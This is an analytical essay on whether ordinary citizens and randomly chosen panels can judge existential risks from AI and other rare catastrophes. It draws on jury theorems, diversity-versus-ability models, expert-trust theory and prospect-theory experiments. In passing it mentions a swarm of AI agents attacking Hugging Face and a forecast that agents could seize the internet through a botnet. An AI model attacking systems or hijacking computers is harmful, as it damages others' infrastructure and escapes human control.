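# Can ordinary citizens judge existential risks from AI and other rare, catastrophic hazards?

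## Which judgements are at issue, and what would make them sound

Some hazards are so rare or so new that there is no record to learn from, and so large that a single occurrence would be a catastrophe. Governments mostly leave them to specialists. Psychologists and political theorists have long asked whether laypeople can judge such hazards well, and in 2026 the question became a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI). A layperson here is someone without specialist training in the particular hazard, so a physicist is a layperson about vaccines.

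In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development deliberately. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The head of OpenAI agreed within hours. Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. Eleven days later the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, took up that point in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They proposed that a citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and of national governments, help to set the pace. An earlier version of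 the idea appeared in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). If randomly chosen citizens are to help decide how fast a possibly catastrophic technology advances, it matters a good deal whether they can judge this well.

### Existential risk and tail risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal, where a terminal harm is one from which the victims cannot recover). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

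The second half of that definition is unclear. Greaves (2023) surveyed existing definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and found basic choices still open, including whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. Most people can picture extinction, but what counts as curtailed potential depends on what they think humanity might have become. Two survey respondents who give different estimates may therefore simply have imagined different events.

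A tail risk is a possible outcome with low probability and very large harm. The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a curve showing the probability of each outcome. Tail risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. A dam failure that destroys a city is a tail risk but does not threaten the human species. A large enough asteroid impact is both. Bostrom wrote that bodies a kilometre or more across hit Earth about once every half a million years, and thought that only the larger of these would be likely to end human life.

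People dispute whether AI belongs in both. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from negligible to above 10%. In September 2026, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, an Anthropic employee gave a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill us all" within the decade, while President Trump complained of people "bringing up things that won't happen". Calling AI a low-probability hazard therefore means taking a side in the dispute. "Unknown probability" is the safer description, so findings about how people handle very small probabilities apply to AI only if the probability of catastrophe is in fact very small.

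### Three tasks in one decision

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, disagreed about whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one species into another. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists argued in public on both sides, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). The city gave the question to a board of ordinary residents.

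That decision combined three tasks. The first was to estimate how likely an altered organism was to escape and start an epidemic. The second was to decide which scientists to believe, since they disagreed, by looking at their reasons, their records and what they stood to gain. The third was to decide whether the risk was acceptable in exchange for new medicines and new knowledge. Even if everyone had agreed on a probability of, say, one in a million, the city would still have had to make that third judgement, knowing that the laboratory's neighbours would carry much of the danger while people everywhere would share the benefit.

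Only the questions of how likely a catastrophe is and how much to trust the experts have factual answers. Probability estimates count as factual because some fit the evidence available at the time better than others. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom points out that this was physically impossible, as physicists now know, but that it was still a real risk in the sense that matters for decisions, because people could not rule it out given what they knew then. Evidence alone does not settle how much danger is worth accepting. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives great weight to the harm of delaying medical progress. Someone with a different history could accept all his facts and weigh them differently without making a mistake.

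*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar distinction. It argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. This seems right, but it leaves out a task that falls between the two, which is weighing the experts' views. A panel can hardly avoid that task when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

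The tasks are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A panel that sets its limit at one in a million cannot apply that limit until someone judges whether a given technology exceeds it. The chance of disaster also depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger varies with how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems. He heads a company that builds these systems and so has an interest in saying this, but the logic holds. The question "What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe?" is incomplete unless it specifies the pace of development and the safeguards. A respondent who expects strict laws may give a lower number than one who expects none, even if they agree about the technology.

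### Four tests of soundness

Agreement with experts cannot show that a layperson's judgement of AI risk is sound, because the experts disagree with each other and their judgements need testing too. Four other tests apply to specialists and the public alike.

One standard for a sound judgement is accuracy against outcomes. Someone who makes many forecasts is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance should happen.

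Coherence is a weaker demand. It requires only that people give the same answer to the same question however it is worded. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, gathered five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used a different wording and a different sample, so the 22-point gap does not prove that the public has no stable view. "Too fast" and "should slow down" are also different questions, since a person can think AI is moving too fast but oppose slowing down for fear of what a rival country would do with a pause. A researcher looking for a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused only by rewording the same question, has to split one sample at random and give each part a different wording.

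A sound judgement should also change in response to good evidence and argument, but not in response to bad evidence. A common complaint about the public is that vivid events sway it. People usually attribute this to availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Consider someone who grew more worried about AI after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The headlines may have swayed her, or she may have learned something from the attack. Amodei, who is not a layperson, names the same incident as one of the two things that convinced him a slowdown was necessary. Her change of mind alone does not show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether an equally gripping story with no evidential value would have moved her as far, and whether strong but dull evidence would have moved her at all.

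The last test is whether a judgement fits the judge's own considered values, and it bears most directly on how much risk to accept. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI as people judge airlines. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Someone who endorses the airline standard on reflection but accepts a far larger danger from AI has a problem by her own standards. She fails the test if she doesn't notice the problem, but she can resolve it by tightening her view of AI, loosening the standard, or naming a difference between the two cases (larger benefits, say) that justifies treating them differently.

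### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Arguments about most forecasts can be settled by checking whether the forecasts were accurate, but this test is not available for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave nobody to check the result.

Surviving a hazard is weak evidence of how likely catastrophe was. Suppose that before the atomic test one physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 1,000,000. The first would have given the atmosphere a 0.999 probability of not burning, and the second 0.999999. These probabilities are so close that, after the atmosphere did not burn, an observer who had trusted the two physicists equally should favour the second by odds of only about 1.001 to 1. If the two figures were annual risks, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the lower one by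 20 to 1.

Bostrom adds that people formed their attitudes to danger by trial and error, on hazards such as epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents, and that nobody can learn this way from a disaster that permits no second attempt. He is right that this is a reason to distrust ordinary intuition, but it applies equally to a physicist's intuition.

Because the accuracy of these judgements can't be checked directly, we have to rely more on the other tests and on proxies, which are similar questions that resolve within months or a few years. Good proxies are harder to write than they look. In his September essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This claim has a useful deadline, September 2027, but "could be capable" does not describe an event, and if no such takeover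 occurs, his supporters can say that the safeguards worked. A usable proxy names something that people on both sides will recognise when they see it. Even then, skill at forecasting next year's incidents may not extend to forecasting existential catastrophe, and there is no direct way to check that it does.

### What an error in a small number costs

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For a hazard that would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 8 million lives at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 8,000 lives at 1 in 1,000,000. Both probabilities sound tiny, and they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

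In an invented example, delaying a technology would remove the risk of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, but would cause 100,000 deaths because new medicines would arrive late. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the delay prevents, on average, 80 times as many deaths as it causes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the delay causes more than twelve times as many deaths as it prevents. The two are equal at 1 in 80,000. An error in estimating such a small probability can therefore change whether delay is the better policy, even when everybody agrees about the size of the disaster and the value of the medicines.

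Elicitation, or how people are asked for a probability, therefore matters. On a scale of whole percentages, both figures round to zero. A respondent who wants to say "very unlikely, but not impossible" will probably choose 1%, and 1% of eight billion is 80 million expected deaths, ten thousand times the figure for one in a million. It would be rash to base a policy on that answer or to conclude from it that the respondent cannot reason.

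If the true chance is nearer 10%, most of this difficulty disappears, because the expected loss is 800 million lives and an error of a few percentage points changes nothing in the example. Expected loss is also only one way to compare options. It treats eight billion deaths as eight billion times as bad as one death, which some people reject because extinction would also cut off every later generation. Others refuse to let very small probabilities govern large decisions, however large the expected loss. Better estimates will not end these disagreements, because they are about what matters.

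### Panels of citizens

An ordinary opinion poll usually gives people no briefing and a few seconds for each question. A citizen panel, which scholars often call a "mini-public", is any group of citizens that hears evidence and discusses a public question before giving its view. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, or sortition, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines as the random selection of a group representative of the wider population. Choosing by lot keeps out volunteers with a cause and makes it hard for a lobby to pick the members.

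Random selection does not guarantee that a panel will mirror the population. Such panels usually have tens or hundreds of members (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If a fifth of a country holds some view, a purely random panel of 100 will typically contain between 12 and 28 people who hold it. Many people also decline the invitation, and those who accept may well be more interested in politics or have more free time. Organisers can balance a panel by age, sex and region, but balancing it by temperament is harder, and how anxious or trusting people are could matter a good deal when the subject is catastrophe.

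Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are easy to confuse. A citizens' assembly meets over several days and writes recommendations, as France's Citizens' Convention on Climate did when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policy proposals. In a deliberative poll, members answer a questionnaire, receive a briefing, discuss the matter with one another and experts, and answer the questionnaire again. They need not agree on anything. Similar discussions can involve far more people than an assembly usually does. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites online small-group deliberations about bullying in virtual reality that Meta ran in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

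A deliberative poll shows how far, and in which direction, each member's views moved. A comparison group that answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussion can show how much of that movement would have happened anyway. An assembly produces a verdict with reasons, which is closer to what a government needs. But when nearly all its members agree at the end, they may have been persuaded by good arguments, or they may have wanted to get along with people they had sat beside for several weekends. It is very hard to tell which unless someone recorded their views at the start.

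## Theoretical arguments for and against relying on non-experts

A panel whose members all agree may still be wrong, so the case for consulting laypeople needs a reason to expect a group of them to be right. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the oldest one in 1785, when he argued mathematically that a large group of mediocre judges can be far more reliable than any one of its members.

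### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that voters err independently, so that one person's mistake gives no clue about anyone else's. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

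$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to be a majority. If 101 people are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, which is more often than a single expert who is right 70% of the time. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse.

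The theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, so it applies to how much risk to accept only if that question has one, such as what a society would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) allows that a fact of this kind could count as the correct answer, provided it exists before anyone votes. The theorem is also limited to two options, but this matters less because a panel can vote on whether the chance of disaster exceeds, say, 1 in 1,000.

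Voters can meet the requirement that p be above one half without being able to recognize a rare hazard. If 1 in 100 new technologies is catastrophic, someone who calls every one of them safe is right 99% of the time. A country of such people would have a p of 0.99 and would vote unanimously to go ahead with the catastrophic one. A more useful version of the theorem requires voters to be right more often than wrong both when the hazard is real and when it is not. That condition is much harder to meet, and a good overall record does not show that anyone meets it.

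### When people make the same mistake

Condorcet's least realistic assumption is that voters judge independently. Even people who have never met follow the same news, use the same concepts and rely on the same evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot does not remove these common causes.

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the damage. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, then n people carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With r = 0.1, which is a weak correlation, 101 people are worth about nine. Nine independent voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority about 62% of the time, not 84%, and the expert who is right 70% of the time now beats them. Recruiting more people hardly helps, since at this correlation even an entire nation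 is worth no more than ten. (The rule is exact for the variance of an average and only approximate for a majority vote.)

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem in which the evidence usually points people to the right answer but sometimes misleads them. Larger groups are still more likely to be right, but their chance of being right levels off at the probability that the evidence points to the right answer. So if there is a 70% chance that the evidence now available about AI does so, a vote by everyone on Earth would have about a 70% chance of being right.

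Specialists also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and often work for the same few employers. A hundred specialists may therefore provide only a few independent judgments. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. The fact that laypeople share errors therefore doesn't show that experts would do better, unless the laypeople's shared error is larger or the experts' knowledge more than makes up for their own error.

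### Averaging estimates

A group that wants a number rather than a verdict can average its members' estimates. Here there is an exact result that needs no assumption about independence. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their estimates:

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

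where t is the truth, the x's are the individual estimates and x̄ is their average. The proof takes one step. Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group average. When one squares these sums and averages them, the cross terms vanish, because the distances above and below an average cancel.

Suppose three people estimate how many serious accidents a certain type of laboratory had in a decade, and the true number is 8. They say 3, 6 and 12. Their squared errors are 25, 4 and 16, which average 15. The estimates average 7 and have a variance of 14. The squared error of the average is 15 − 14 = 1, so the average misses by 1, while each person misses by at least 2.

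Now suppose all three have watched the same alarming documentary and each raises their estimate by 10, to 13, 16 and 22. The variance is still 14, but the average squared error has risen to 95. The group's squared error is therefore 95 − 14 = 81, so the group misses by 9, while the first person alone misses by only 5. Averaging removed the disagreement among the three but none of the bias they shared.

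More diverse guesses increase the variance that the formula subtracts, but they usually increase the average squared error too, so the group does not necessarily become more accurate. If the original three had said 0, 6 and 15, the variance would be 38 instead of 14, the average squared error would be 39 instead of 15, and the group would still miss by 1. Romaniega (2023) makes a related point in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, arguing that ability and diversity do not play symmetrical roles in this result, although its popularisers write as if they did.

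A shared bias is especially likely for tail risks because probabilities cannot go below zero. When the true figure is tiny, a careless answer can be far too high but only slightly too low. If 99 people say one in a million and one person says 10%, the average is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what nearly everyone believes. The median, or middle answer, is still one in a million. Using the median protects a group from a few wild answers, but it does not help if most of the group has rounded up to 1%.

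### Does diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's voters only choose between options they are given, but groups also search for solutions together. The best-known argument for including non-experts is about this kind of search. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, ran a computer simulation with 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" was a list of three numbers from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11), which set how many points ahead it checked for a higher value. It moved whenever it found one and stopped when none of its three steps led to an improvement. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and they kept taking turns until none of them could find a higher value.

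Over 50 trials, a team of the ten individually best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while a team of ten solvers drawn at random reached 94.53. When the numbers could go up to 20, which makes the solvers more varied, the best solvers reached 93.52 and the random ones 96.08.

The best solvers tend to resemble each other, so they get stuck in the same places. In an example adapted from Romaniega, there are four solutions, a, b, c and d, in order from worst to best. Anna can improve a to b and c to d. Ben can only improve b to c. Anna is the better solver on average, but two people with her skills who start from a both stop at b, while Anna and Ben together reach d.

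Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough group of solvers drawn at random beats an equally large group of the best individual solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver can always find the best solution alone, that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than any other.

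Landemore made this result central to her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that on most political questions, nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking will matter. In her view, including many people is therefore the best way to get the variety the theorem requires, and a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than a council of experts. AI may be dangerous in ways that engineers have not considered, which makes this an attractive argument for a citizen panel on AI.

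The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both the theorem and its use. She found that the theorem is false as stated unless one adds the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. With that assumption it becomes trivial, because it depends on clones, or copies of the same solver. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. Ten thousand throws will produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, so "the best fifty" are all copies of one solver and can do no more than that solver alone. The group containing all six therefore does better. This result gives no guidance to an employer choosing among real applicants, who do not come in copies.

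Hong and Page's simulation does not use clones, but Thompson objected that it shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. She reran it with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Kuehn (2017), defending the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, argues that most of her criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether it is valid, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn does grant that her point about randomness is valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute shows the need for better measures of diversity. In the most recent defence, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) argues that critics have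 been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to real democracies. By contrast, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

That last verdict seems fair, and there are further reasons not to rely on the result here. In one typical run of the simulation, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so nobody in the model is incompetent. The values on the circle are also random, so there is no pattern for an expert to learn. Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise the use of the model to rank democracy above government by experts, and a model in which expertise is impossible is certainly a poor test of that claim. Most importantly, everyone in the model recognises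 a better solution on sight. This may be roughly true when a group looks for ways to break a proposed safeguard, because a successful attack is obvious once somebody finds it. But if one member of a panel puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, nobody can tell which estimate is better by looking at the two numbers.

If random selection is what makes these groups succeed, Thompson's objection supports the case for choosing panels by lot.

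### Rational ignorance and rule by the competent

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic reason to expect little from ordinary voters. Learning about public affairs takes time, and one vote among millions almost never changes the result, so a sensible person does not bother to learn. Economists call this rational ignorance.

A majority can choose correctly even when most voters are ignorant, as long as their errors roughly cancel out. Suppose that 1% of a million voters know the right answer and the rest guess at random between two options. The guesses split almost evenly, so the 10,000 informed voters almost always decide the result. But if 51% of the uninformed voters choose the wrong option, it gets about 505,000 votes and wins. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters do have such biases.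 He compared the public's answers with those of professional economists and found large differences that income and ideology did not explain, such as a stronger suspicion of markets and foreign trade. He argued that people keep the false political beliefs they like because holding them has no consequences for the individual.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to have incompetent people make high-stakes decisions for them, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by an incompetent jury. He therefore takes seriously forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test or giving a body of experts a veto. If his argument works anywhere, it should work for decisions about a technology that might kill everyone, since few decisions have higher stakes.

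Limiting decisions to people who pass a test of competence requires choosing a fair test, which is difficult. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he denied that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that nobody can identify the more competent beyond reasonable doubt, and that people excluded by a test could fairly refuse to accept its results. In the case of AI, an exam in machine learning would admit many employees of AI companies and exclude most of the people who bear the risk. It would also test the wrong thing, since people can know how to train a model without knowing how likely models are to end human life. No exam could grade people's views on how much risk to accept, because that question has no agreed correct answer.

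Landemore replies to these critics that quizzes measure what individuals know, not what a group can work out, and that educated elites may make systematic errors of their own. Caplan's method does depend on treating economists as the standard of truth. That may be reasonable for the effects of tariffs, but experts cannot serve as that standard for AI catastrophe because their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

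Downs's argument is also much weaker for a panel than for an electorate. If the other 100 members of a 101-person panel are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance that they split evenly and leave the decision to the last member is about 8%. A member with that much influence, whose employer or organiser has freed several days for the task, has good reason to listen carefully. Caplan's point that people indulge false beliefs when they face no penalty for being wrong applies better to panels, since members face no penalty for being wrong about extinction. But the same is true of experts, because nobody will ever score their forecasts.

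### The novice and the two experts

A panel that hears from experts who disagree has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without becoming an expert. The novice seems unable to judge the issue directly, because the experts know things the novice does not. Goldman therefore considers five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what other authorities think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

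If one expert answers every objection and her opponent leaves several unanswered, novices have some evidence that she knows more, even if they cannot tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman warns, however, that quick and smooth replies may only show practice in debating. The AI dispute may be easier for novices to judge than most, because several of its central arguments, about what goals a powerful system would have or how rival companies would behave, use little mathematics. But a plausible prediction can be false even if its defenders answer every objection.

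A panel of citizens that learns only how many experts take each side can be misled, because it cannot tell how many of those opinions are independent. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to call a technology dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is not. Her warning should then double a listener's odds that it is. A second warning from an equally reliable and fully independent expert doubles them again, but one from an expert who would have repeated the first one's opinion whether or not it was true adds nothing. Ten independent warnings would therefore multiply the odds by 1,024, while warnings from one expert and nine who simply repeat her would multiply them by 2. Goldman's test is whether the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when she is wrong. Researchers who worry about AI have often read the same few authors, and those who do not worry may well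 have learned their view from the same few teachers.

Credentials share this weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established experts certify people who have mastered what those experts believe. A doctorate in computer science is good evidence that someone understands neural networks, but no institution certifies people in forecasting extinction.

Evidence about interests is often the easiest for an outsider to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% with drug-company sponsors. In AI, many of the people who know the most about the newest systems own shares in the companies that build them. Critics of those companies have interests too, since their research grants, book sales and reputations can depend on the danger being real. Guerrero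 suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that a novice often has no expert at hand whom she has good grounds to think sincere. If she knows everyone's interests, she can better discount what they say, but she still won't know by how much.

The last of the five sources of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best. An ordinary person cannot predict an eclipse but can see on the day whether the astronomer was right, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right must know something. A panel judging extinction risk has no such record to check. It can use proxies instead, such as who foresaw the recent pace of AI progress, and it can ask who trained with people whose skill has been tested, which Goldman also recommends.

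This does not mean that the panel should simply defer to experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) explains that scholars have told novices to judge the experts rather than the issue because training gives experts a significant advantage. It is uncertain how large that advantage is in estimating the chance of human extinction. An AI researcher plainly knows more than a novice about what current systems can do, but her training helps her much less in predicting how governments will respond to a warning or how a conflict between people and machines would end. A careful panel would trust her on the first subject and question her closely on the other two.

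### Whether discussion helps

These arguments depend on how accurate each person's judgment is and how similar people's errors are, and discussion changes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who deliberate share their sources, so each person has more to draw on and will usually judge better. But relying on the same sources also makes their errors more alike. Sometimes the shared sources are misleading or a confident speaker sways the group, and discussion makes everyone's judgment worse.

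A rough calculation shows how these effects trade off. When the 101 people are each right 55% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their majority is right about 62% of the time. If discussion raises each person's chance of being right to 60% but also raises the correlation to 0.5, the majority is still right only about 62% of the time. If discussion raises each person's chance to 70%, with the correlation still at 0.5, the majority is right about 73% of the time.

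Theory alone cannot establish how far laypeople's errors about tail risks are shared. If the errors are mostly random, a large panel would cancel them out, but if most people overestimate the same dangers for the same reasons, a panel of any size would repeat the mistake. To find out, researchers would need to compare many people's estimates for hazards whose frequency has been measured and check whether they err in the same direction. To test whether discussion helps, they would need to run deliberative polls on questions with known answers and check whether participants move towards the truth or only towards each other.

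## Laboratory experiments on small probabilities

In a laboratory, psychologists can tell people how likely a hazard is, so that they don't have to estimate it. If an experimenter tells a participant that a gamble has a 1% chance of costing her $400, her choices show only how much that 1% matters to her. A citizen panel would be in roughly the same position if experts agreed on the probability and left the panel to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

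### How much a 1% chance counts

The best-known measurements come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), in which 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Tversky and Kahneman used these choices to work out which sure loss each student found as bad as a given gamble. A 1% chance of losing $400 costs $4 on average, but the median student found it as bad as losing $14 for certain. A 1% chance of losing $200 costs $2 on average, and the median student found it as bad as losing $3.

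Tversky and Kahneman summarised the choices with a curve, the probability weighting function:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g}+(1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it receives in the choice. If g is 1, the two are equal. For losses, the median g was 0.69, which gives w(0.01) = 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0417 / 1.0508 = 0.0397. A 1% chance of a loss therefore counts as if it were about 4%.

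The weight describes how people choose, which can differ from how likely they think the loss is. A student who would give up $14 to escape a 1% chance of losing $400 may know that the chance is 1%, so the experiment is not evidence that people overestimate rare hazards. Under the standard theory of rational choice, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability, the behaviour is still an error.

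Larger stakes do not remove the overweighting of small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which master's students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. They still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But not every experiment finds this pattern. In *Risk Attitudes of Children and Adults*, people aged 5 to 64 chose between simple gambles and the gambles' expected value, and adults on average used the stated probability. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured probability weighting and several other attitudes to risk in 1,730 people, and found that the usual models built on these measurements predicted insurance choices poorly. The probability weighting curve is a fair summary of some laboratory choices, but it would be a mistake to treat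 it as a fixed property of the human mind.

### Ignoring a rare loss or paying too much to avoid it

Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so even the 1% example lies outside that range. For a chance of one in a million, their formula gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000, which is 72 times too large, and the exaggeration grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* that people who behaved like this would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price. Real people do not insure this way. Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious in their original *Prospect Theory* (1979). They thought people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, and they did not claim to know how their curve behaved near zero.

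In *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977) described imaginary urns of 1,000 balls to participants. One urn held a single blue ball that carried a loss of 1,000 points. Another held 250 blue balls that each carried a loss of 4 points, and four more urns fell between these extremes. Every urn had an expected loss of one point, and insurance always cost one point. Participants preferred to insure against the frequent small losses rather than the rare large one. One possible explanation they offered was that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss when its probability falls below some threshold.

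A later experiment found the opposite. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure*, gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but he used money instead of points and described the odds as losses per thousand instead of using coloured balls. About 60% of them insured against the loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance, and only 28% against the one with a 1-in-4 chance. Theil concluded that the design of the original experiment had produced its result. *Exaggerated Risk* also reports that several studies have found people more cautious when the same odds are presented as an insurance decision than as a gamble.

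Even in Vienna, four in ten students declined fairly priced insurance against the rarest and largest loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, found a starker division when they took bids for insurance against a $4 loss at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents and some people bid nothing while others bid far more. They saw a similar split when they raised the loss to $40, and 50 rounds of experience did not remove it.

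An average can hide such a split. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids 80 cents against an expected loss of 40 cents, the average bid is exactly right even though every individual bid is off by 40 cents. A vote would do worse than the average, because the larger group would win. A randomly chosen panel would probably contain both kinds of people, and its verdict on a rare hazard could depend on how many of each it happened to include.

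A panel on AI would have no agreed probability to work with, and vague odds seem to make people's judgments worse. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss, some exact and some ambiguous. Many participants would pay nothing, and many others offered surprisingly large amounts. With ambiguous odds, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Making an ambiguous probability 1,000 times larger had almost no effect on the offers. This is the most troubling result, because a factor of 1,000 was enough to change which policy was better in the earlier example of a delayed technology. How worried people were mattered much more than how likely they thought the loss was.

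Not everyone behaves this way. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, an online experiment over several periods, participants learned the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and 63% of them acted consistently with the standard theory. Ignoring a rare loss may also be sensible in daily life. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people would weigh rare losses properly if finding out the true probability took no time or effort. This is close to the argument for rational ignorance, and it is encouraging for panels, since a briefing removes most of that effort. But the effort cannot be the whole explanation, because some of McClelland's participants bid nothing even though they knew the probability was 1%.

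### Learning the odds from experience

Outside the laboratory, people often learn about a risk from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared this with learning from stated odds. Half of their 100 students in Haifa read the odds of each gamble on a screen. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked, seeing a random result each time, before choosing one to play for real money.

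In one problem, which resembled an insurance decision, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

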